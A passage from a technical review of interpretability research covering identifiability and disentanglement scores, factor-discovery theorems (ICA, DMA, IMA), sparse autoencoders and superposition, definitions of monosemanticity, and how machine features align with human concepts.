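Whether B belongs to the third class also depends on the definition. Eastwood and colleagues require each function *hⱼ* to be invertible, and a shuffle of four levels is invertible. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) also requires each function to be smooth. On a continuous scale, a smooth invertible function must either always rise or always fall, so it can't shuffle values as B does. This definition therefore includes the second condition that Marconato and colleagues added so that names would keep their meaning.

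How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on the use, such as naming the units afterwards. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits from only the sums of pairs. If a network's only errors are consistent one-to-one swaps, such as outputting 4 for every 8, a lookup table can correct them. If it outputs 6 for two different digits, a lookup table can't tell them apart. A lookup table would therefore repair B but not A, whose first unit outputs 5 for four different objects.

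A one-to-one match between units and factors is not enough to measure an effect. Suppose a grower wants to know how much a fertiliser adds to the size of apples, and the available unit outputs the cube of the size. Growing from 1 to 2 and growing from 3 to 4 are both gains of one level, but the unit rises by 7 in the first case and 37 in the second, so its average change doesn't give the average effect on size. If the grower only needs to hold size constant while studying something else, the cube works just as well as size itself. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that several variables that only need to be held constant can even stay mixed in one block, provided that the mixing is invertible.

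Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest the minimum level of identifiability for some common interpretability tasks. Recovery up to a linear map is enough for classification, because a linear classifier can absorb the mixing into its weights. Steering may need only recovery up to blocks, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs each element to be recovered separately. They leave it to experiments to find the weakest level that works for steering or editing.

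### Which scores detect which ambiguity

The disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness scores (*D*, *C*, *I* and *E*) can tell these classes apart when the true factors are known. Eastwood and colleagues proved the following for readouts with as many units as factors, all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

- *I* = *E* = 1 means recovery up to an invertible linear map.
- *D* = *C* = *I* = 1 means recovery up to reordering and element-wise distortion.
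- *D* = *C* = *I* = *E* = 1 means recovery up to reordering and sign.

If *D* and *C* are both 1, the table of importances pairs each unit with exactly one factor. If *I* is also 1, the pairing loses no information, and if *E* is also 1, there is no distortion to undo. For Readout A, *I* and *E* are 1, but *D* and *C* are 0 because a linear probe puts equal weight on both units. For Readout B, *D*, *C* and *I* are 1, but the shuffled colour unit lowers *E*.

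The results with *D* and *C* hold only if a unit gets an importance of zero exactly when the probe does not use it. A measure that averages a unit's contribution over many inputs can violate this condition by giving zero to a unit that helps on some inputs and hurts on others. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the importance measure in their neural-network experiments may have this flaw.

Mueller and colleagues applied the same reading to SAEs on two small language models, using sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. *D*, *I* and *E* were high and *C* was low, so they concluded that the SAEs identify the concepts up to a linear map but not up to sign and order. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an SAE has far more than four features. The scores show that a linear probe can read the concepts off the features, but not that a linear map leads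 back from the concepts to the features, which an invertible map would require.

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, the one applied earlier to Readouts A, B and C. *CausalVerse* (2025) gives a stricter form, which pairs each of the *K* factors with a different unit, choosing the pairing *π* with the largest total correlation:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|\,\text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\,\big|.$$

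For A and B, this gives the same scores as before.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) treats the MCC as a proxy for recovery up to reordering and invertible distortion. But Readout B, which recovers both factors in that sense, scores lower than A, which mixes them. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of values, partly fixes this. A unit that outputs the cube of size has an ordinary correlation of 0.95 with size and a rank correlation of 1, but for B's colour unit both correlations are 0.

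The MCC can also be too high. A readout with units 2*c* + *s* and *c* + 2*s* scores 0.89 when colour and size are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the units mix the factors in the same way. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the score of such linear mixtures approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated. They also found that units filled with random numbers scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples, because the matching step selects the largest chance correlations. Mueller and colleagues guard against both problems by choosing the feature for each concept on one set of sentences and scoring it on another set, in which the concepts vary independently.

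### Four theorems for a trained network

Much of the work on disentanglement concerns how to train a network. Leemann and colleagues start from one that somebody has already trained. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding *e*, a list of *K* numbers, and they assume that the embedding is a linear mixture of *K* factors:

$$e = Dz,$$

where *D* is an unknown invertible matrix. A discovery method returns a matrix *M* with one direction in each row. It succeeds if, for every *z*,

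$$Me = PSz,$$

where *P* reorders the factors and *S* rescales them. In Readout A, *D* has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a successful *M* has the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). Readout B falls outside this set-up, because no matrix turns colour into shuffled colour.

Two classical methods recover the factors if the factors have a suitable distribution. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds perpendicular directions along which the embeddings are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie along perpendicular directions of equal length in the embedding. PCA fails on readout A because colour and size vary by the same amount, so the readout's own units are also uncorrelated and PCA cannot distinguish *c* and *s* from them. Leemann and colleagues think that real networks are unlikely to store factors along perpendicular directions.

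Independent component analysis, or ICA, works for any invertible *D*, but the factors must be fully independent and at most one may be Gaussian. The sixteen objects meet these conditions, so ICA could recover colour and size from Readout A. Many real factors don't meet them, such as a person's height and weight or a bird's wing and head colours.

Leemann and colleagues therefore added two theorems that allow any distribution of the factors but restrict how the factors change the image. For example, an image might contain two bars, each with its own brightness, and an encoder might output the sum and difference of the two brightnesses. The sum responds to the left and right bars with strengths (1, 1), and the difference with (1, −1). Half the sum plus half the difference responds with (1, 0), so it responds only to the left bar. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) searches for combinations whose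 responses don't overlap on any pixel. If each factor affects a separate set of pixels, the only such combinations are the factors themselves, up to order and scale. The encoder must also ignore any change to the image that no factor could cause.

DMA can't separate the colour and size of a single object, since both affect the same pixels. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) only requires the effects to be perpendicular, meaning that when two responses are multiplied pixel by pixel, the products add up to zero. The sum and the difference of the two bars also meet this requirement, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so it doesn't exclude the mixture. The theorem therefore adds the condition that the relative strengths of the effects must differ between at least two images. If the response to the left bar is twice as strong in a second image, the response to the sum is (2, 1) and the response to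 the difference is (2, −1). The products then add up to 3, so the mixture no longer meets the requirement.

### How the methods did on images

Leemann and colleagues first built two image sets to match the theorems. FourBars has three bars that change from black to white and one that moves up and down, so each factor affects its own pixels, but the effects are equally strong everywhere. ColorBar has a single bar that varies in colour, width and position. As predicted, only DMA recovered the factors perfectly on FourBars, and only IMA did on ColorBar. The encoders were exact formulas scrambled by a random matrix, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show that trained networks meet the theorems' conditions.

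The next tests used trained networks and Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes with six factors, including floor colour, wall colour, and object shape and size. The researchers resampled the scenes to correlate pairs of factors, trained four kinds of VAE on them, and searched the embeddings. They also trained an ordinary image classifier. The table gives some of their scores, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one factor and vice versa.

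| Network and correlated factors | Original units | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, floor and background | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FactorVAE, orientation and size | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Classifier, no correlation | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Classifier, floor and background | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The headline 29% improvement comes from the first row and compares DMA with the VAE's original units. Compared with ICA, the improvement is about 12%. DMA scored best in eleven of the twelve combinations of VAE and correlated pair, though some gains were only 2 to 4%. In the twelfth, FactorVAE with orientation and size, every method scored worse than the original units.

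A score of 0.64 is far below the perfect recovery in the theorem. The researchers explain that the VAEs encode some factors nonlinearly, which violates *e* = *Dz*, and that Shapes3D only roughly satisfies the conditions of DMA and IMA. The two classifier rows are better evidence for the theory. ICA was far ahead when the factors were independent and fell behind DMA when they weren't, as the assumptions predict. A guarantee can therefore help someone choose a method even when its conditions hold only approximately.

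The last test used a large classifier, a ResNet50 trained on photographs of 200 bird species. The true factors of bird photographs are unknown, so the researchers couldn't compute the score. Instead, they compared thirty discovered directions with attributes that people had annotated. One DMA direction ran from mostly black birds to white ones and correlated strongly with the label "primary color: white". DMA's directions usually matched the attributes more closely than those from PCA or ICA. This is evidence that people can name the directions, but not that the directions are identifiable, because a direction that mixes whiteness with, say, a bright background could correlate with the same label.

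### Later guarantees

The theorems for trained networks require linear encoding and as many factors as the embedding has dimensions, and later work has varied both requirements. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) drops the linear form. It relies instead on sparsity in how the concepts affect the data, and proves that they can be recovered up to reordering and element-wise distortion. This result is more general, but the recovery is weaker because the scale of each concept remains undetermined.

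*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) keeps the linear form and studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. It uses Varimax, a rotation that psychologists have applied to questionnaire data since 1958. Moran and Aragam explain that Varimax rotates the axes towards non-Gaussian solutions, and that no one proved when this finds the true factors until 2023. The CLIP paper extends the proof to concepts of different strengths and recovers them up to reordering.

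SAEs have more features than the layer has neurons, so identifying their features requires a different argument. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* adapts a classical one. The features are identifiable up to order and scale if at most *s* are active at once, all combinations of *s* features occur, the activations are exact weighted sums of the feature directions, and any 2*s* of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The last condition involves 2*s* directions because it has to rule out two different codes, each with *s* active features, that give the same activations. Subtracting one such code from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2*s* directions equal to zero, which independence makes impossible.

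Ordinary SAE training doesn't impose this condition on the directions. With 300 active features, any 600 directions would have to be independent, and nobody could check every group of 600 in a dictionary of millions. It is also doubtful that all combinations occur in real text. The framework allows checks on an SAE after training, but the theorem alone gives no guarantee for the SAEs people use.

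Another approach, the sparse shift autoencoder, trains on the difference between the activations of two inputs. If the inputs differ in only a few concepts, the difference should be a sum of only a few directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues report a guarantee that this recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, without labels for which ones changed. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, these autoencoders had the best or nearly the best MCC among the unsupervised methods. But on Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two language models, they did not beat a public SAE that has no such guarantee.

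### What "true factors" could mean for a language model

All of these results refer to true factors, which for a computer-generated scene are the settings of the program that drew it. The text a language model reads has no such list of settings, so a critic can reasonably ask what the model's features are supposed to recover.

The same problem arises outside language. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe an electric current that heats a resistor. Instruments can measure the temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but only two of these can vary freely, because the temperature determines the resistance, and the voltage is the current times the resistance. A readout of all four and a readout of only temperature and current would both describe the circuit completely, so somebody has to choose the list of factors even when the physics is fully known.

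Joshi, Mueller and colleagues respond by treating the true factors as "formal reference variables" rather than as things to be discovered. These variables are used to state which distinctions an interpreter could recover from the available variations and assumptions. They compare this to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers. The relevant structure is what stays the same under every permitted change of description.

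On this view, what can be recovered depends on what the interpreter can observe or do. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and telling them apart takes a magnet. Similarly, if every text in a collection either praises films or complains about phones, sentiment and topic always change together, and a sparse shift autoencoder trained on pairs of these texts would find one combined variable. Adding complaints about films would let it separate the two, just as testing a small red object would show whether Readout D responds to "reddish" or "large".

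Testing a guarantee still requires a labelled reference, so Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from a grammar with four chosen concepts. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a related shift in the theory to a less ambitious goal, from recovering the true causal variables to recovering the concepts that matter for a task.

The reply answers the charge that guarantees for language models are meaningless, but it changes what the assumptions do. If the factors are only a reference, then assuming they are independent specifies which directions count as interesting, rather than making a claim about the world that could be false. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues endorse this reading. ICA can then be understood as searching for the most independent directions, and DMA as searching for directions that respond to separate parts of the input. The two methods could return different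 features for the same network, and each would be correct by its own specification.

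## Monosemanticity: units that respond to one concept

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders try to find units that each respond to one concept the network has learned, without choosing a list of factors in advance. They then examine what activates each unit to work out which concept it responds to.

Single neurons often respond to more than one concept, like the one that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text. "Towards Monosemanticity" proposes that this may happen because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept corresponding to a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts by finding those combinations.

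### More concepts than neurons

The explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a layer has more concept directions than neurons. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$(1,\ 0), \qquad (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To read a concept, a later layer can take the weighted sum along its direction and replace negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the layer reads the right concepts at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the layer outputs nothing. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Real layers have hundreds or thousands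 of neurons, which allows a great many almost perpendicular directions, so concepts interfere with each other much less.

The first of these two neurons responds to all three concepts, which makes it polysemantic. But polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Readout A, with its neurons *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, is polysemantic without superposition, because it has two neurons for two factors. A network can even have a good reason to mix factors like this. If its task depends on colour times size, it can use

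$$cs = \frac{(c+s)^2 - (c-s)^2}{4},$$

which replaces a multiplication of two numbers with the squares of single numbers, and those are easier to approximate with ordinary neurons. For colour 3 and size 4, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12.

The distinction affects which methods can work. Disentanglement researchers usually assume there are no more factors than dimensions, so an invertible map can undo the mixture, as ICA does for Readout A. No linear map can recover three freely varying concepts from two activations. An SAE gets around this because it relies on few concepts being active at once and has a nonlinear encoder, which uses ReLU. Research on disentanglement also tends to concern factors such as colour, which has a value for every object, while research on monosemanticity tends to concern concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which is absent from almost every text.

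### How sparsity could remove the linear ambiguity

Sparsity might also remove some of the ambiguity that identifiability theorems leave. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training a network recovers the factors up to a linear map, and that sparse coding can then recover them up to order and scale.

For the training step, they rely on a theorem that a classifier's representation is a linear function of the factors if the data come from a particular process based on clusters and the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss. To illustrate this, they gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The representations of the first two pictures added up to roughly that of the third. Adding the pictures themselves would only give a blurred overlay.

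Sparsity helps with the second step. Suppose two factors *a* and *b* are usually zero and almost never active together, and two neurons output *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. When only *a* is active, the activation vectors lie along (1, 1), and when only *b* is active, they lie along (1, −1). Together they form a cross whose arms point in the directions of the two factors. Any other pair of axes would need two active units for most inputs. The round Gaussian cloud had no such arms, and neither do the sixteen objects, since every object has both a colour and a size.

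When the factors outnumber the neurons, Klindt and colleagues turn to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If at most *K* of *N* factors are active at once, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to

$$K \log\left(\frac{N}{K}\right).$$

For 300 active features out of 34 million, roughly the figures for the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, this is about 3,500, multiplied by a constant that depends on the details. Ten times as many total features, with 300 still active, would raise it only to about 4,200. In principle, then, a layer can hold far more concepts than it has neurons.

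The assumptions of the two steps don't quite match. The theorem about classifiers assumes as many neurons as factors, and its factors vary over a sphere and need not be sparse. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Compressed sensing also assumes that the directions are already known, while an SAE has to learn them. Klindt and colleagues also cite a proof that SAEs can't recover sparse codes optimally even where recovery is possible, because the encoder is too simple. Their proposal explains why a sparse dictionary could find the factors, but it doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found them.

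They would judge success on real data by how interpretable the features are, assuming that a mixture of two true features is harder to interpret than either feature alone. This assumption is often plausible, but it fails for the fruit grader, who reads *c* + *s* as ripeness.

Adding directions also loses information about which properties belong together. A picture of a tiny red object and a large blue one contains the same four properties as a picture of a tiny blue object and a large red one, so a network that only added the four directions would represent both pictures identically. Klindt and colleagues give the same example with coloured triangles and squares. A network that has to tell such pictures apart needs more than this sum, perhaps units for combinations of properties. A feature for "tiny and red" could therefore reflect what the network computes, rather than a failure to separate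 size from colour.

### Are SAE features purer than neurons?

Several groups have compared SAE features with the original neurons, using different measures of purity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three existing measures and proposes another.

One of the three compares the images that activate a unit. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP and had a separate image network judge how similar each pair of images was. If $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images *n* and *m*, and $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is the weighted average

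$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but that version couldn't produce the scores of 1.00 in the results.)

In CLIP's last layer, the neurons scored 0.0135 on average and the SAE units between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the type and size of the SAE. The SAEs' extra width doesn't fully explain the difference, because in an SAE with exactly as many units as the layer had neurons, about 90% of the units scored higher than the original neurons. The scores depend heavily on which image network is used to measure similarity, though. With a different network, the neurons scored 0.48 and the SAE units 0.54 to 0.62.

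Part of the gap may come from how the score treats weak activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 50 pictures of parrots and 0.1 on 49,950 other pictures. Pairs of parrot pictures then make up only about 0.01% of the total weight, so the neuron scores little better than a random selection of images would. If its other activations were exactly zero, the parrot pictures would determine the whole score. SAE units are exactly zero on most inputs and ordinary neurons rarely are, which would explain why almost all the neurons had nearly the same score.

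A study with 71 people avoids this problem because participants saw only the 16 images that activated each unit most. Given the images for two units, they picked the set whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 pairs. When the scores differed by between 0.1 and 0.2, which is about the average gap between the SAE units and the neurons, agreement fell to 66%. The score therefore tracks people's judgments, but an average gap of this size is modest evidence.

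Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) counted how often concepts share units in language models in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four word classes, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the listed neurons were on all four lists. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, the share fell to roughly 18%.

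They also measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. Their separability score is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On encyclopedia texts from 14 categories, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the smaller SAE and 0.680 for one with about 65,000 features. But a high score doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one concept. A unit that always outputs 1 for sport, 2 for politics and 3 for science would score 1, although it responds to all three.

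Averages over a whole dictionary can also be misleading because a few features can account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten features active most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on a typical input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. The features that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable and were more likely to duplicate other features. If only ten features in a dictionary of 10,000 are mixed, 99.9% of its features are monosemantic, but those ten could be involved in a large share of any explanation. Stronger sparsity may not help, since sparser SAEs usually concentrated more of their activity in a few features.

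The studies agree that SAE features are purer on average than neurons. They don't give a common estimate of how much purer, and *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* still describes the monosemanticity of SAE features as unreliable.

### Five tests of a single concept

These measures differ partly because researchers mean different things by "one concept". In 2026, *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguished five tests in current use. Depending on the test, a unit counts as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has behaviour that a short description covers, has a single causal role in the network's computation, or can't be split into smaller components.

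The same unit can pass some of these tests and fail others. A unit that counts how many times a network has repeated some internal step, like the counter in a program's loop, has a simple role, but the texts that activate it may have nothing visible in common. The "red and large" unit that a network could learn from the orchard photographs would have two roles if later layers used it to judge ripeness, which depends on redness, and to choose a box, which depends on size.

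| Test | Counter for an internal step | "Red and large" in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | No | Yes |
| Reliable detection | No, the input contains no such concept | Yes, for redness and size alike |
| Short description | Yes, for someone who knows the procedure | Yes |
| Single causal role | Yes | No, it stands in for two variables |
| No useful further split | Yes | No, separate units would explain the two decisions better |

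According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, only the last two tests define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other tests either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or identify properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. On this view, the counter is monosemantic and "red and large" is not, even though the second would look much better in a list of top-activating images.

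Referring to a level of detail settles some disputes by making the answer depend on what is being explained. If a machine sorts the sixteen objects into sixteen boxes, splitting the "tiny and red" unit adds nothing to an explanation of how it chooses a box. If the machine rejects everything red, a single unit for red gives a less clumsy explanation than four units that each combine red with a different size. This is sensible, but anyone who claims that a unit is monosemantic then has to specify what the explanation is for, much as anyone who claims identifiability has to specify which differences between solutions don't matter.

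It also changes which evidence is relevant. The image-similarity and separability scores only relate activations to inputs, so neither can establish that a unit has a single causal role. Templeton and colleagues made two checks on a few selected features. For specificity, they had another language model rate how well the text that activated a feature matched its description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The second check, the only one of the two that bears on causal role, was to change the feature's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

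*Understanding AI from the Inside* includes the causal condition in its definition of a polysemantic neuron. The neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing those responses must affect behaviour associated with both. A neuron that responded to cats and cars would not qualify if later layers did not use its response to cars.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The internal counter raises doubt about how much a dictionary of features can explain. Much work on SAEs suggests that a network represents every variable it uses as a direction, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If both were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole network. Critics call this view the strong feature hypothesis. Successful probes and steering vectors support a weaker claim, that networks represent many variables as directions and that some of these are easy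 to understand.

A network doesn't have to be made of separately meaningful parts. For example, a chess program might compare thousands of possible continuations and then play the strongest move. It has a number somewhere that represents its decision, but it may have no unit that represents the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. A language model might likewise follow a rule through many small adjustments, none of which represents the rule. Finding a direction for Arabic text also doesn't show whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet alone or by its grammar as well.

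A unit's meaning can also depend on where the network uses it. One part of a model might use a unit to track whether a noun is singular or plural, even though the unit's strongest activations across all texts come from something much narrower. A name based on those activations would miss the unit's grammatical role.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. It can just list more combinations, as Readout C does, and if it is large enough, it could have one feature for each training input. Every feature would then have coherent inputs, but the dictionary wouldn't show what different inputs have in common.

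These objections don't make the features SAEs find any less real. Someone can find a worrying concept inside a model even if most of the model's computation has no neat description. But proving a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous requires the strong hypothesis, which nobody has shown to hold.

### What purity costs

Even where a network does consist of separate concepts, SAE training may have a reason to mix them. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe three quantities that pull against each other. The *rate* is the average number of active features per input. The *distortion* is the average squared reconstruction error. For a dictionary of *m* features, the *polysemanticity* is

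$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(\hat v_i, v_\ell)\right),$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and the $v_\ell$ are the directions of the true concepts. *P* is 0 if every feature points along a single concept, and it grows as features mix several.

Suppose two concepts always fire together, with probability 0.2, and have perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1. A single feature in the direction $v_1 + v_2$ reconstructs both perfectly, so the distortion is 0. The feature is active on 20% of inputs, so the rate is 0.2. It makes a 45-degree angle with each concept's direction, and the squared cosine of that angle is 0.5, so *P* = 0.5.

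A pure dictionary can't match this. A feature for the first concept alone also has a rate of 0.2, but it leaves out the second concept on 20% of inputs, and each omission adds an error of 1, so the distortion is 0.2. A second pure feature would remove the distortion but double the rate to 0.4. Mencattini and colleagues prove the general rule for pure dictionaries in their simplified setting:

$$\text{distortion} + \text{rate} = \text{average number of active concepts}.$$

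Each active concept either takes up one feature or causes one unit of error. The total here is always 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the joint feature.

In this extreme case, nobody could tell from the activations that there were two concepts, because the layer would output only 0 or $v_1 + v_2$, and a single concept in that direction would produce the same data. The 0.5 depends on someone specifying the concepts beforehand, which the SAE researchers hoped to avoid.

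Mixing two concepts in one feature can lower the distortion even if the concepts don't always occur together. Suppose a dictionary has room for two features but the apples vary in three ways: 30% are red, 30% are bruised and 25% are large. The best pure dictionary leaves out "large", for a distortion of 0.25. If 20% of all apples are both red and large, the dictionary can replace "red" with "red and large". This new feature misses the 5% that are large but not red and the 10% that are red but not large, so the distortion falls to 0.15. In general, replacing "red" with the joint feature lowers the distortion if more than half of red apples are large.

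The incentive to mix concepts depends on how often they occur together, not on whether they are correlated. If 60% of apples are red and 60% are large, independently of each other, then 36% are both and only 24% are red without being large, so the joint feature is still better than "red" when "large" would otherwise be left out. Making the factors independent therefore doesn't always remove the incentive to mix them, though it usually does for rare concepts, because independent rare concepts seldom occur together.

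Mencattini and colleagues also prove, without relying on the simplified setting, that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion. A stricter limit leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so the best of them can't be better than before. They summarise this as purity never being a free lunch, which slightly overstates the result, since the theorem allows the rate to stay the same. Their results on how much the rate increases assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, and features that are plain sums of concepts. They acknowledge that real activations don't satisfy these assumptions.

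The SAEs on CLIP show a similar pattern. With one active unit per image, the average similarity score was 0.37, but the SAE reconstructed only 31% of the variance. With fifty, it reconstructed 75% and the score fell to 0.07. The rate also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purity on reconstruction. Still, researchers who choose an SAE for its pure units may get one that leaves out much of what the layer contains.

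For real language models the true concepts are unknown, so nobody can calculate *P*. Mencattini and colleagues instead used the trade-off to check nine substitute measures on existing SAEs for Gemma models. They reasoned that if one SAE has a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, a good measure should not rate it as less polysemantic. On one type of SAE, a score based on automated descriptions broke this rule in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best measure, based on simple probes, broke it in 35%. On another type, eight of the nine measures did worse than chance.

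The check is less decisive than these figures make it look, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each rate and distortion, while the check compares trained SAEs, which may not be optimal. A badly trained SAE can have a higher rate, higher distortion and more mixed features than a good one, so even a perfect measure would break the rule by ranking the two correctly.

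## Human interpretability: features that people can name and use

A unit can respond to exactly one concept and still mean nothing to a person who doesn't have that concept. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a relation, in which a representation is interpretable if it lets a machine and a *specific* person communicate. On their account, the claim that a feature is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

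### The world, the machine and the person

The account distinguishes three sets of variables. The factors *G* are whatever in the world causes a picture or text. A machine and a person both observe the picture or text, but neither sees *G* directly. The machine turns what it observes into units, *M*, and the person turns it into concepts, *H*, which are the only variables of the three sets that come with names.

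*H* need not match *G*. For example, a colour-blind person can't tell certain wavelengths apart, although they help cause the picture. A unit that recovered the wavelength perfectly would count as disentangled, but this person couldn't check it against anything they see.

Disentanglement research mostly compares *M* with *G*, whereas a person who wants to use the units needs a match between *M* and *H*. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used the first comparison in place of the second. It assumed that the user already understands some of the factors, such as hair colour and nose size in photographs of celebrities. That is reasonable for hair colour, but nobody can confirm an assumption about the user by studying the network.

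A match with *H* also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A tool that translates a network's activations into familiar concepts may produce a readable account of something the network doesn't compute.

### Transferring names

To name the units, the person plays the knob game introduced with Readout B, in practice using labelled examples as the knobs. For example, they collect pictures that differ in colour, feed them to the network and look for a unit that changes with the colour labels.

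Marconato and colleagues call the units aligned if each one can be written as

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where π(*j*) is the factor matched to unit *j*, $N_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$ is the rule that turns the factor into the unit's value. They state the definition for factors that the person understands, and then apply it in the same form to the person's own concepts. It has two conditions:

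1. While the matched factor stays fixed, the unit doesn't change, even if somebody forces the other factors to new values.
2. As the matched factor rises, the unit's average value always rises or always falls.

People can still name and use features that have been reordered or rescaled, or a feature that follows a curved relation, such as the cube of size. Several units may share a name. For example, a person can call two units "temperature" if one gives it in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

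Readout B, with its shuffled colour levels, satisfies only the first condition. Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the second separately, by checking whether pairs of factor values that are further apart also give outputs that are further apart. The rank correlation between these two distances is 1 for B's size unit and −0.9 for its colour unit. The colour correlation is negative because neighbouring colours give outputs two or three apart while more distant colours give outputs only one apart, so anyone who reads similar outputs as similar colours will almost always be wrong.

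### Why disentanglement is only half of alignment

The proof that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition uses the causal test described earlier. A unit passes this test if holding some single factor fixed stops forced changes to the other factors from affecting the unit.

Suppose first that a unit depends only on its own factor and some noise. If we hold that factor at a value *g*, the unit's outputs follow the distribution $p(M_j \mid g)$ no matter how we change the other factors, so the shift is zero and the unit passes.

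Suppose that a unit passes but depends on two factors, colour and size. Since it passes, holding one of them fixed must be enough. If that one is colour, then for each colour the outputs have the same distribution at every forced size, so the unit doesn't depend on size, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with the factors swapped, or with more than two.

Neither half of the proof uses the shape of $\mu_j$, so a $\mu_j$ that shuffles values passes, just as a linear one does. A unit that outputs 7 for every object also passes, because its output never changes.

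### How strict the match has to be

The two conditions are sometimes too strict. A map reader who is used to north and east can also work with "along the street" and "across the street", although each new coordinate mixes both old ones. *GlanceNets* mentions rotated coordinates in a footnote as a harmless kind of mixing. The 2023 paper builds this into a weaker definition, which allows concepts to mix inside a block only if the person can follow the transformation.

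Which transformations people can follow is a psychological question. They can probably follow a block that mixes two coordinates of a position, but not one that mixes nose shape with sky colour. Most people also couldn't follow some invertible distortions of a position, even though these lose no information. Marconato and colleagues sensibly leave it to user studies to find the limits, so the definition can't settle a disputed case by itself. For example, the fruit grader's reading of *c* + *s* as ripeness might count as harmless mixing or as a different concept.

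Alignment is also needed only for the concepts that an explanation uses. An explanation of why a network classified an apple as ripe requires the network's concept of "red" to match the person's, but its concept of "blue" may never come up.

Alignment alone doesn't ensure that people will understand a network. A distracted or overloaded person can misread even a perfectly aligned explanation. Names also lead people to expect certain causal links. Anyone who knows that hot metal glows expects a change in temperature to change the colour. Suppose a network has one unit aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour, but no connection between them. Heating real metal changes both units, but raising the temperature unit directly changes only that unit. Someone who relies on the names to predict the effect of this edit will be wrong, even though the names correctly describe what the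 units represent.

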